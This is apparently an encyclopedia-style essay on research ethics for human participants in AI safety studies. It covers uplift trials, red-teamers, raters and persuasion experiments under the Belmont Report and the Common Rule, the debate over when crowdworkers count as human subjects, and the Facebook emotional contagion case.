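# Research ethics for human participants in AI safety studies and red-teaming

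## The people AI safety work depends on, and the ethics rules it inherits

Research ethics for human participants is the body of principles, laws and review procedures that limits what investigators may do to the people they study. It developed mainly in medicine and psychology. AI safety research, which studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, faces the same rules because much of its evidence has to come from people. Researchers can use a computer to score a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on a virology exam, but to learn whether the model would help a beginner in a laboratory, they need to study beginners doing laboratory work.

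People take part in AI safety work in four main roles: novices in tests of whether a model helps them with a dangerous task, red-teamers who try to make a model misbehave, raters who judge a model's output, and members of the public whom a chatbot tries to persuade. One person can hold several of these roles on the same day.

### Four roles

Novices take part in uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, usually by comparing them with a group that has only internet access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had safety training but no instruction in technique, and about half could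 consult models running without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. The researchers kept the chat logs and search histories, tracked who completed which task, and surveyed participants about their frustration and effort.

Some of that monitoring is needed because the "treatment" in an uplift study is a commercial chatbot, which the control group can often use on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out this weakness, which most drug trials don't share. Hong's team therefore blocked email and messaging apps on the study laptops, and also blocked chatbots for the internet-only group. Future studies may monitor participants even more closely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, recommends focusing more on how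 the help works and less on statistical significance, which means observing people as they use the model.

Participants get whatever the study pays and some laboratory practice, but the benefit that justifies the study goes to others. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), results of this kind inform model release decisions, safety thresholds and public policy. These results depend on few people. The earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include one with eight participants, one with ten and one with 57.

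A red-teamer deliberately tries to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output, to find its weaknesses. The US military coined the term for soldiers who played the enemy in exercises. Anthropic, which makes Claude, once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers (people who take on small paid tasks online) and told them to "make the AI behave badly", according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The same workers then judged how harmful the replies were. If the developer fixes the weaknesses that red-teamers find, later users benefit. The developer also benefits, because business customers want predictable products and investors want reassurance.

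Raters, also called annotators or data labellers, read, label or rank what goes into a model or comes out of it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether models give useful advice or merely sympathetic advice. The researchers paid raters £9 an hour to read and score replies to fictional requests for help. They kept the scores as a check on their measurements and collected no personal data.

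In a persuasion experiment, researchers have a chatbot try to change what someone believes, chooses or does, and measure how far it succeeds. A typical participant marks on a scale how strongly she agrees with a political claim, discusses it with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and marks the scale again. The researchers keep both answers and the conversation. The results give some evidence of how dangerous a manipulative chatbot would be. But the experiment is designed to change the participant's opinion, and she may leave with one she did not hold before.

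### What the rules were built for

Nazi physicians experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the war crimes trials at Nuremberg produced a code for judging such experiments. In the United States, the Tuskegee study tracked untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment from them long after it was generally available.

Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services hosts it online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited. Investigators must therefore obtain voluntary consent from people who have received and understood adequate information, and must let them withdraw. Beneficence means avoiding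 harm to people, maximizing the possible benefits of research and minimizing the possible harms. It requires setting out the risks and benefits systematically beforehand, cutting the risks to those the research needs, and asking whether it needs human subjects at all. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. Investigators must therefore choose subjects for reasons connected with the problem under study, not because they are easy to find, in a weak position or easy to manipulate.

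Justice gets less attention than consent in discussions of AI testing, and it probably deserves more. Gillespie and colleagues describe growing efforts to move red-teaming from employees to outside vendors, often overseas. Sending the most unpleasant testing to wherever labour is cheapest would raise a question of justice even if every worker signed a consent form.

An institutional review board (IRB) applies these principles. It is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts, and in the United Kingdom and elsewhere it is called a research ethics committee. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects (subpart A of *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations), sets the membership and powers of American boards. A board has at least five members, including one whose concerns are mainly scientific, one whose concerns are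 mainly non-scientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project stay out of its review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can later halt a study that departs from the board's conditions or is associated with unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one without the board's approval.

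To approve a study, the board must find that the investigators have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy are adequate. Under the Common Rule, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research. This limit matters a good deal for AI safety because the board can weigh the importance of discovering that a model helps people make pathogens when it reviews an uplift study, but should not weigh what a hostile reader might later do with the published finding.

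How much scrutiny a study gets depends largely on whether it involves more than minimal risk. Research is minimal-risk when the harm or discomfort that investigators anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. If a minimal-risk study belongs to a category on a government list, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve it without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people and AI systems in cyber defence, received this expedited review from the Rutgers University board.

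Not all four roles are clearly minimal-risk. Scoring replies to made-up requests for advice surely is, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* described it that way. It is harder to argue that weeks of unsupervised work in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms carry only the risks of daily life, even after safety training. For red-teamers, the risk depends on what material they see and how much of it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned workshop exercise in which participants trick a chatbot into revealing a password, which is unlikely to distress anyone. The same paper notes that repeated exposure to harmful content has caused psychological harm to crowdworkers and content moderators.

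Persuasion is difficult for a different reason. The concern is that a person's beliefs may change, which may cause them no discomfort, and the definition gives a board little help in deciding whether that change is a harm. Half an hour with an insistent chatbot also looks ordinary, because people meet advertisers and canvassers all the time.

### Why the roles fit badly

The Belmont principles assume an investigator who plans a procedure and a subject who undergoes it, so that the investigator learns something about people or about a treatment for them. The commission distinguished research from practice, which it defined as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client. Red-teaming is not practice in this sense, and much of it is not obviously research either, because the red-teamer works on a product and the developer wants a list of its faults.

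Red-teamers are often employees of the company whose systems they test. Gillespie and colleagues observe that these staff usually have secure jobs but may not be in a position to refuse a request, and that secrecy agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Someone trained on the Belmont Report would see a problem of voluntariness, since the commission that wrote it warned about pressure from people in authority, especially where sanctions are possible. A manager would see an ordinary assignment. Neither view is unreasonable. Research ethics gives subjects a right to withdraw, whereas employment gives workers a wage, some legal protection and a duty to do the job.

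Other red-teamers are volunteers. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people, including security consultants, doctoral students, beginners and children, tried to make large language models produce harmful content. They took part by choice, but the Common Rule requires additional safeguards for children in research, and an event like this has no obvious point at which a review board would step in.

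Red-teamers are hard to protect as research subjects mainly because they also resemble investigators. A red-teamer chooses the line of attack, decides whether to continue and interprets the results, whereas a patient in a drug trial does not set her own dose. Zhang and colleagues note that red-teamers expose themselves to harmful content that they help create. Investigators usually protect subjects by choosing a safer procedure, but a red-teamer makes up the procedure as she goes, and any limit on what she may try also limits what the test can find. A developer can rotate red-teamers, let them skip topics or stop them after an hour, but it can't expect them to discover anything new if they have to follow a fixed protocol.

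Nobody outside the companies knows how common each arrangement is. Gillespie and three other Microsoft researchers wrote their article as an essay, without survey data, and they complain that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. The article does establish that the arrangements exist and that they differ in ways that matter for ethics, above all in who can say no.

Institutions disagree about whether raters are human subjects, roughly defined as living people about whom an investigator gathers information. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) found that some institutions and researchers treat all machine learning crowdworkers as human subjects, while others hold that they almost never are.

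The novice in an uplift study comes closest to the traditional research participant, because they are taking part in a randomised trial. But the traditional rules fit imperfectly in two ways. First, they mainly protect the participant, while the gravest feared harm from the knowledge involved would fall on strangers. Second, paying participants for success may improve the study but compromise their consent. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, incentives may have a dramatic effect on how well people perform, so researchers who want to imitate a motivated attacker have a scientific reason to pay for success. The Belmont commission, however, counted an excessive reward as undue influence on consent. Methodological guidance will not settle this. The five principles in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concern valid measurement and transparent reporting,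 and none of them covers how to treat participants.

Persuasion studies use the same kind of participants as psychology research, but their scale may be unfamiliar. In a footnote to the Belmont Report, the commission declined to set policy on social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. It suggested that a successor body address the subject. Testing persuasive chatbots on large numbers of citizens arguably counts as social experimentation.

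### Three questions that people run together

People who ask "Does this need ethics approval?" can be asking at least three things: whether the law requires a review, whether a review would be wise, and what the organisers owe participants with or without one. Much of the confusion about AI testing comes from answering only the legal question.

Whether the law requires ethics review depends on facts that have little to do with what participants experience. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Its definition of research excludes some activities, including authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions. So the same red-teaming exercise, with the same prompts and the same effect on the people reading the replies, might need a board's approval when a university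 runs it as federally funded research, but not need it under this rule when a defence agency runs it as an authorised operation.

Review brings in people who have no stake in the result, and the Belmont commission's general rule was that an activity with any element of research should undergo it. However, review takes time that a developer close to a release may not have, and a board used to questionnaires and blood samples may not understand what a model without its safety classifiers can produce. The second objection is weaker because a board may invite outside experts to advise it, although they cannot vote. The case for review looks strong when novices handle laboratory organisms or people spend weeks eliciting graphic material, regardless of who funds the study. For an hour of scoring bland advice, review is close to a formality, but it also takes little effort. Researchers who hope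 to publish have a further reason to seek review, because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors in its checklist whether they described the risks to participants and obtained a board's approval or its equivalent.

Organisers owe participants warnings, protection from avoidable harm and a fair sharing of burdens, regardless of who funds the work or whether it counts as human subjects research. Approval does not guarantee that organisers have met every obligation. The Common Rule's criteria for approving a study do not include fair pay, whereas the NeurIPS code of ethics, as *Bounded Reasoning* reproduces it in its checklist, expects at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country. Even if a company lawyer correctly concludes that a red-teaming contract is not human subjects research, the contractor still needs to know whether she can turn down a topic, and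 whether her secrecy agreement lets her talk to a therapist about what she has read.

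## When a tester or rater counts as a human subject

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines "research" and "human subject" in a section of the Common Rule, *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). A later final rule from HHS (2024) made no substantive amendments to the regulations, so the definitions still stand.

Under the rule, research is any systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include testing and evaluation. A living individual is a human subject if an investigator conducting research obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living individual is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them. Biological samples count in the same way as information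 but seldom matter in AI testing.

Several of these words have their own definitions. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and changes investigators make to a person or her surroundings for research. Interaction is any communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject, so sending a crowdworker instructions and receiving her answers probably qualifies. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if she gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

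Put together, the definitions make a test of four questions:

1. Is the activity a systematic investigation?
2. Is it designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge?
3. Does an investigator obtain information by intervening or interacting with a living person, or else handle identifiable private information?
4. Is the information about that person?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the activity is not research with human subjects. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the Common Rule, has a similar decision tree. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, went through it at a workshop summarised in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024).

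Most organised AI testing is a systematic investigation, because a team gives testers instructions, collects the outputs and counts the failures, unlike a few engineers informally trying odd prompts. It is harder to say whether the work is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. The Common Rule excludes four kinds of activity from research: scholarship and journalism about specific individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and authorised national security operations. Product testing is not on that list, but a company that only wants to fix one product may not be seeking generalizable knowledge, even if it watches its testers closely. Jenkins pointed out that an evaluation of a specific activity can involve people and still not be research, because nobody will learn anything general from it.

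### Information from a person and information about a person

The fourth question is the hardest one to answer about crowdworkers in machine learning. Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers do not become human subjects just by supplying information about something other than themselves.

Some crowdworkers plainly are human subjects. In one experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, researchers paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage of text. A second group saw the same passages but had to write questions that a language model would answer wrongly, and earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the task had changed the workers' behaviour. The second group's work was close to red-teaming, and these workers were human subjects because the researchers analysed their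 performance to learn about crowdworkers in general.

More commonly, researchers hire workers to label data, for example by marking the parts of speech in a text, and then train a model on the labels. Here too, the researchers interact with the workers and use the information they get. They also hold some information about the workers, such as payment details. But they publish findings about language or the model.

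Review boards define human subjects research differently. Whittier College's board says that interviews focused on "things, products, or policies" may not qualify, such as asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's board counts a project as human subjects research, whatever the information is about, if the researchers will present or publish the data and either interact with participants or have access to identifiable private information. A rater who scores chatbot replies for a published paper would probably be a human subject under Loyola's policy but not under Whittier's.

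Kaushik and colleagues favour the narrower reading. Researchers sometimes do the labelling themselves, and the paper argues that the same task should be classified the same way whoever performs it, so the researcher and the crowdworker are either both human subjects or both members of the research team. Kaushik and colleagues prefer the second option because a researcher who labels her own data is not experimenting on herself, and her labels help to build the study's tools rather than serve as the evidence it analyses. They add that if everyone who supplied useful information counted as a subject, so would the members of every laboratory, since colleagues exchange information all the time. They call this absurd and conclude that such crowdworkers add to the researchers' labour capacity.

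That seems right for labelling parts of speech. Red-teaming is harder, because the same transcript can contain information about both the model and the person testing it. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a study by Xu and others in which crowdworkers tried to draw unsafe replies out of a chatbot so that the researchers could train safer models. What the workers typed was not about them in the relevant sense. But the researchers also built a taxonomy of offensive language, which someone could use to work out what kinds of abuse each worker was inclined to use or good at using.

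Few papers show that anyone considered the question. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examined 703 papers that used crowdsourcing and appeared at three leading language-processing venues between 2015 and 2020. By the count that Kaushik and colleagues cite, only 14, about 2 per cent, described a board's review or an exemption. The other teams did not necessarily break the rules, because some had no human subjects on the narrower reading and others may have gone through review without mentioning it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, commonly seek review before they collect data from annotators, so the low rate in language processing is partly a matter of custom.

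Much of this work would probably qualify for an exemption, such as the one for benign behavioural interventions. But as Kaushik and colleagues read the rule, researchers may not declare their own work exempt and must describe the project to a board, which decides.

### How researchers can avoid review by splitting a study

Machine learning researchers often collect data before they know what questions they will use it to answer, and often publish it for others to use. Kaushik and colleagues argue that this creates a loophole that lets researchers escape oversight without changing what they do to participants.

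Suppose a team collects written answers from crowdworkers, replaces the workers' names with codes and releases the data. If the team analyses only the answers, it has no human subjects on the narrower reading. A second team that uses the codes to study the workers may have none either, because it has never interacted with them and cannot identify them. Geva and colleagues did roughly this with several released data sets. They found that models trained on examples from some workers did not generalise to examples from others, and they trained models to predict which worker had written an example. If the teams that collected the data had run this analysis themselves, they would have needed review by a board, which would have looked at how they treated the workers. Removing names protects workers from later exposure, but it is not evidence that the collecting team treated them properly.

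A single team could do the same by submitting two protocols. Under the first, it collects all the data and analyses only the information that isn't about the workers. Under the second, it removes the workers' names and analyses the information about them.

Kaushik and colleagues propose amending the definition of a human subject so that releasing information obtained through interaction counts in the same way as using, studying or analysing it. A team would then need approval before collecting data it planned to release if others could use that data to ask questions about the workers, even if the team removed the names. Later users would need approval only if they tried to re-identify someone. Because a team can split its own study without releasing anything, Kaushik and colleagues also propose that boards review linked studies together as a portfolio, an idea they take from drug development.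 They ask researchers to go back to the board when their questions change, and boards not to automatically treat all crowdwork as human subjects research. They also want OHRP to explain what it means for information to be "about" someone.

The amendment that Kaushik and colleagues propose on releasing data might cover more than they intend. Whenever a data set has a code for each worker, someone can study whether some workers answer differently from others, so much ordinary labelling would need approval. Teams could avoid this by deleting the codes, but then nobody could check whether a model had learned the habits of a few workers instead of the task, which is the question Geva and colleagues studied. Portfolio review depends on researchers foreseeing their questions, but in machine learning the questions often arise after the data have been collected, a weakness Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge.

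### What federal advisers have said

OHRP does not appear to have published the explanation of "about" that Kaushik and colleagues wanted. The closest thing to a federal answer is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a group of experts that advised the head of HHS.

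SACHRP considered whether AI validation, which includes activities such as collecting data only to train or check an algorithm, is research. Some people argue that such work is not designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The committee accepted this argument only where developers intend to use the algorithm solely on the original data set. If they want a tool for a broader community, or for data that nobody has collected yet, the committee thought they were doing the same thing as developers of a laboratory diagnostic test and should face the same degree of oversight. This passage appears in the version the committee approved in October 2022, but not in the version it approved that July, which HHS also hosts.

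SACHRP was mainly discussing medical records, social media posts and other large collections of data, but its reasoning extends fairly naturally to chatbots. A developer that red-teams a general-purpose model wants to know how the model will behave with future users, not just how it behaved in the tests. If that is generalizable knowledge, most red-teaming before a release is designed to produce it. A developer could object that knowing the faults of one product is not general knowledge, however many people use the product. This objection is plausible when the developer is looking for bugs in a single application, but weaker when it is studying a type of attack that may work on many models.

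SACHRP also took the view that the words "about whom" in the regulation were not meant to make anyone ask whether identifiable private information is about the individual it identifies, and that this question would needlessly complicate decisions about exemption. It had in mind cases such as researchers who collect photographs of faces from websites without wanting to learn anything about the particular people in them.

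SACHRP and Kaushik's team disagree less than it seems, because Kaushik's team mostly addresses information researchers obtain through interaction, while SACHRP was discussing identifiable private information. A board could follow both by asking what anonymous labels are about and skipping the question for private records linked to a named worker. But a rater's legal status might then depend, oddly, on whether someone had stored her name with her answers.

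No board has to follow SACHRP's opinion. SACHRP (2022) noted alongside that year's recommendations that its documents are advisory and do not represent the official views of OHRP or HHS. Harvard Catalyst's *Federal Guidance*, a list of resources for researchers, includes what appears to be the same document but attributes it to OHRP.

Federal agencies seem to have added little since. According to OHRP, Jenkins told the 2024 workshop about investigators who remove the identifiers from private data, feed the data into an AI tool and might then argue that their study is not "about" anyone. She suspected that boards handle such cases inconsistently, and said that many AI projects do not readily fit the definition of human subjects research. These were a speaker's views, not guidance. According to the University of Maine's summary, more recent notices from the National Institutes of Health, the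 main US funder of medical research, deal with researchers' own use of AI tools in grant applications and in their work.

Boards that want an official answer may have to wait. HHS terminated SACHRP effective 31 March 2025. Its successor's first project concerns research without federal funding, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026), which also notes that OHRP has lost staff, including its director. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says OHRP has about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full strength.

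### Five cases

The cases below assume that the Common Rule binds the organisation running the work, and that the work is systematic.

| Case | Designed for generalizable knowledge? | Interaction or identifiable private information? | About the person? | Human subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in an uplift trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teamer whose prompts alone the researchers keep | Yes, if the aims go beyond one product | Yes | No, on the narrower reading | Contested, probably not |
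| The same red-teamer after a wellbeing survey | Depends on the purpose of the survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the survey is research |
| Raters whose disagreements researchers analyse by demographic group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a separate team analyses anonymous data |
| Tester in an internal product test that the company later publishes | Contested | Yes | Depends on the analysis | Usually not |

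The novices in Hong and colleagues' uplift trial were human subjects, even though the trial tested a model. Investigators test a drug by measuring patients, and Hong and colleagues likewise used records of each novice's progress to learn how much the model helps novices in general. People in the internet-only group were human subjects too, because the researchers needed their data for comparison. Kaushik and colleagues make the same point about patients who receive only the usual care in a medical trial. Hong's team also blocked chatbots for the internet-only group, which was an intervention because it changed the participants' surroundings for research purposes.

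Suppose university researchers ask people to break the safety training of several chatbots, keep the successful prompts without names, and publish an account of which attacks work. The project is research and the researchers interact with the red-teamers, but they analyse information about the chatbots, so the red-teamers are not human subjects on the narrower reading. Loyola's board would probably count them as human subjects, because the researchers interact with people and publish the results.

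Even on the narrower reading, small changes to a study could change the answer. If the researchers compare experts' and beginners' prompts to see who is better at breaking models, they are studying the red-teamers. If they keep names with the prompts, the logs may also be identifiable private information, because a red-teamer who typed something vile at a researcher's request can reasonably expect it not to become public under her name. It would then not matter to SACHRP whether the log was about her or about the chatbot. Deleting the names may not be enough in a team of five, where the investigator can probably tell who wrote what.

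Suppose the researchers also ask the red-teamers after each session how distressed they feel and how they slept. These answers are about the red-teamers, so if the researchers want to learn how the work affects people, the red-teamers become human subjects, even though their main task has not changed. If a manager reads the answers only to decide who needs a break, the survey is not research and does not change the red-teamers' status.

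It is less clear how much of the work the board would then review. Kaushik and colleagues expect a board to examine how researchers interact with participants, which would include the prompting. But if the red-teaming would go ahead without the survey, a board might treat the exposure as part of the job and only the survey as research. It would then review the wording of questions about distress but not the cause of the distress.

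Raters who mark replies as harmful or harmless are in much the same position as workers who label parts of speech. Researchers who measure how often the raters agree, to check whether the labels are reliable, are arguably still studying the labels. They begin studying the raters when they ask whether women and men, or older and younger people, disagree about what is harmful. Kaushik and colleagues treat a similar study as a clear case of human subjects research. In that study, researchers asked each crowdworker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, and analysed how deception varied with gender and age.

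Raters can become human subjects after they have finished working. A team may record age and gender only to recruit a balanced group, then notice a pattern months later. Kaushik and colleagues would want the team to consult its review board before analysing the pattern. If the team instead releases the data without names and another laboratory finds the pattern, the raters may never become human subjects.

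A company has staff try out a chatbot before release, fixes the problems they find and later publishes an account of the test. Whether the test was research depends on its design, and publication alone does not make it research. HHS guidance on quality improvement projects takes a similar position. It says that an intention to publish is not enough to make a project research, because people publish accounts of non-research activities for many reasons. The University of Illinois' *Does publication make it research?* includes a passage from the same guidance saying that a project may involve research even if nobody intends to publish it. OHRP issued this guidance before the revised Common Rule took effect, but the definition of research it relies on has the same wording as the current one.

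So writing up a test probably does not turn it into research if the company designed it only to fix its own chatbot. If the company wanted to predict how the chatbot would behave with the public, SACHRP's comparison with diagnostic tests suggests that the test was research. Even then, the testers are human subjects only if the company analysed something about them, such as how quickly they came to trust the chatbot's answers. The written account may also involve a new analysis of old records. If the records identify the testers and contain private information, that analysis could be research with human subjects even though the test was not.

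Whether a tester or rater counts as a human subject therefore depends a good deal on how the company describes its purpose. If a company lawyer later says that nobody meant to produce generalizable knowledge, few outsiders could contradict the claim.

### The most exposed people may fall outside

Whether someone is a human subject depends on what investigators do with information. A board considers danger only later, when it decides how closely to examine a study that already has subjects. Some of the results look perverse in terms of harm. A red-teamer who spends six weeks getting a model to describe child abuse may not be a human subject, while someone who spends ten minutes reporting whether she trusts a chatbot is one. The definition also gives researchers an incentive not to study how their red-teamers are coping, because doing so may require a board's review.

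Kaushik and colleagues object to loopholes because similar people should get similar oversight however researchers divide up the work. That reasoning can be used against their own position. Two red-teamers who read the same material for the same number of hours are similar in the way that matters most to them, yet a board considers only the one who fills in a survey. Kaushik and colleagues can answer that their principle covers only people about whom researchers gather data. That answer is consistent, but it depends on the assumption that being studied is what creates the need for oversight, and someone worried about exposure to harmful material would not accept that.

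Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can still face risks to their well-being and autonomy, particularly at work. They would protect these people through labour rules and workplace safety, without calling them subjects. There are good reasons for this. A technician who handles dangerous pathogens faces greater risks than most research participants, but nobody thinks she should therefore sign a consent form as a subject of her employer's study. She needs training, equipment, and compensation if she falls ill. Review boards are also short of time already. At OHRP's workshop, Eric Mah, who has led the ethics offices of several University of California campuses, worried about "mission creep" for overburdened boards.

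The argument works best for employees. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that independent contractors and employees may have different workplace protections even when they do the same work. They mention this to show that a worker's contract does not change the nature of the task, which is fair, but the difference in protection also matters for red-teaming because platform crowdworkers are usually contractors. Labour law also generally doesn't require an independent committee to approve a task before work starts, so an employer that has to provide a safe workplace may still be free to decide for itself that a new set of prompts is fit for people to read.

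Kaushik and colleagues seem right that exposure to harm does not make someone a research subject, but labour law does not yet provide all the protection they expect from it. SACHRP recognised part of this problem when it noted that the original regulations, written mainly in response to biomedical harms, disproportionately protect against physical ones. It also referred HHS to separate recommendations on protecting people who are affected by research but are not its subjects. Volunteers probably have the least protection. The people who attacked language models at DEF CON, some of them children, were not the organisers' employees, and if the organisers kept only the prompts, the volunteers were probably not human subjects either.

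## Which organisations must submit to ethics review

A study can have participants who fully meet the definition of human subjects and still need no ethics review in the United States. The scope clause in the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* limits the Common Rule to research conducted, supported or otherwise regulated by a federal department or agency that has formally adopted the rule. HHS's *Common Rule* lists 21 departments and agencies that follow it. Several have an interest in AI, including the Departments of Energy and Defense, the National Science Foundation, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Department of Commerce through its standards institute, NIST.

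The head of each agency makes the final decision on whether a particular activity falls under the rule. Agency heads can also waive requirements for a class of research, or impose them on work that the agency supports but the rule would not otherwise cover.

The Department of Health and Human Services gives privately funded research at private institutions as an example of work the Common Rule does not cover. Drug companies still have to protect their participants, because the Food and Drug Administration imposes very similar rules on trials of products they want to sell. A developer that tested a chatbot as a medical device might have to follow those rules too, but no agency imposes similar rules for general-purpose chatbots. If an AI developer paid a hundred novices to attempt laboratory work with its model, the Common Rule would not require ethics review, however risky the study was, though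 it would if the Department of Energy funded the same study.

A federal contract makes an organisation subject to the rule, but only for the research that the contract supports. A developer that takes Defense Department money for one study can still run its other studies without review. Even the federally funded study may not need review if it counts as an authorised national security operation.

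### Facebook's experiment on its users

Many research institutions apply the Common Rule to all their human subjects research, whoever funds it, according to HHS. A company that works with a university can therefore expect a review board to review the study. The best-known exception is an experiment that Facebook ran in January 2012 and published with two researchers from Cornell University.

For one week, Facebook altered the News Feed (the ranked list of friends' posts) of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread through text. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. One hid some posts containing positive words, and the other hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden when the user loaded the feed, and control groups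 lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages. Software sorted the posts, so no researcher read them. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words.

Facebook did not ask these people whether they wanted to take part. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy, which everyone must do to open an account. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry after publication in June 2014 arose mainly because participants had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

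Cornell's board had decided that it did not need to review the Facebook study. In The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann collected explanations from the people involved. According to the university, Facebook conducted the research independently and Jeffrey Hancock, the Cornell professor, saw only results, so the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research. Under OHRP's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research*, an institution is generally "engaged" in a study when its employees or agents interact with the subjects for the research, obtain their consent, or obtain identifiable private information about them. Students, contractors and unpaid volunteers can all count as agents.

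The accounts of Cornell's role are hard to reconcile. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, but only Adam Kramer of Facebook with analysing the data. Cornell said its researchers' part was limited to initial discussions, analysing the results and working on the paper. The university's wording also varied. In Grimmelmann's collection, Hancock had no access "to any data at any time", but The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014) quotes a narrower version, in which he had no access to individual, identifiable data. The narrower claim is probably enough for OHRP's test.

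The journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), required authors to get their review board's approval for any research on people. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told a reporter that the authors had indicated that the board at their university, Cornell, approved it on the grounds that Facebook filters its users' feeds all the time. She had chaired a review board for a decade and judged that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's. But a board that finds no review is required has not weighed the risks to anyone, so its finding is not an approval.

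The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), then addressed the paper in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He explained that PNAS follows the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data. He added that the rule did not stop the Cornell researchers from using the data. He stood by the decision to publish, but called it a matter of concern that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

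Lawyers and ethicists disagreed about whether Cornell had applied the rules correctly. VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment* reports that the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that OHRP policy did not require a review. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls this sort of arrangement "IRB laundering" because university researchers bound by the Common Rule avoid it by letting a private company run the experiment.

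Cornell's reading is defensible, which is a problem with the guidance. OHRP's test depends mainly on who handles the participants and their data, and little on who designs the study. A professor who plans a developer's persuasion experiment but sees only the summary tables could be in the same position as Hancock.

Cornell's board faced an easier case with *The Upworthy Research Archive*, a collection of 32,487 experiments on news headlines. The board again decided that the federal rules did not apply. This time, the data contained nothing about individuals, and the media company Upworthy had run the experiments years earlier without academic involvement.

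Academics have reason to dislike the present arrangement too. In *United in Big Data*, a study of scholars' opinions on working with companies, many respondents complained that they faced stricter rules than private firms. The study also notes that academics who work with companies risk being accused of doing so to escape regulation.

### State law and publication

The Common Rule lets states give participants more protection, and Maryland has done so. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the state has applied the federal rules since October 2002 to all human subjects research conducted there, whoever funds it. Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes § 13-2002* bans any "person" from conducting research that doesn't follow those rules, with no exception for companies. A private developer that ran an uplift trial in Baltimore would therefore need a board's approval, although it might not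 need it for the same trial in another state. Maryland review boards must also show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material.

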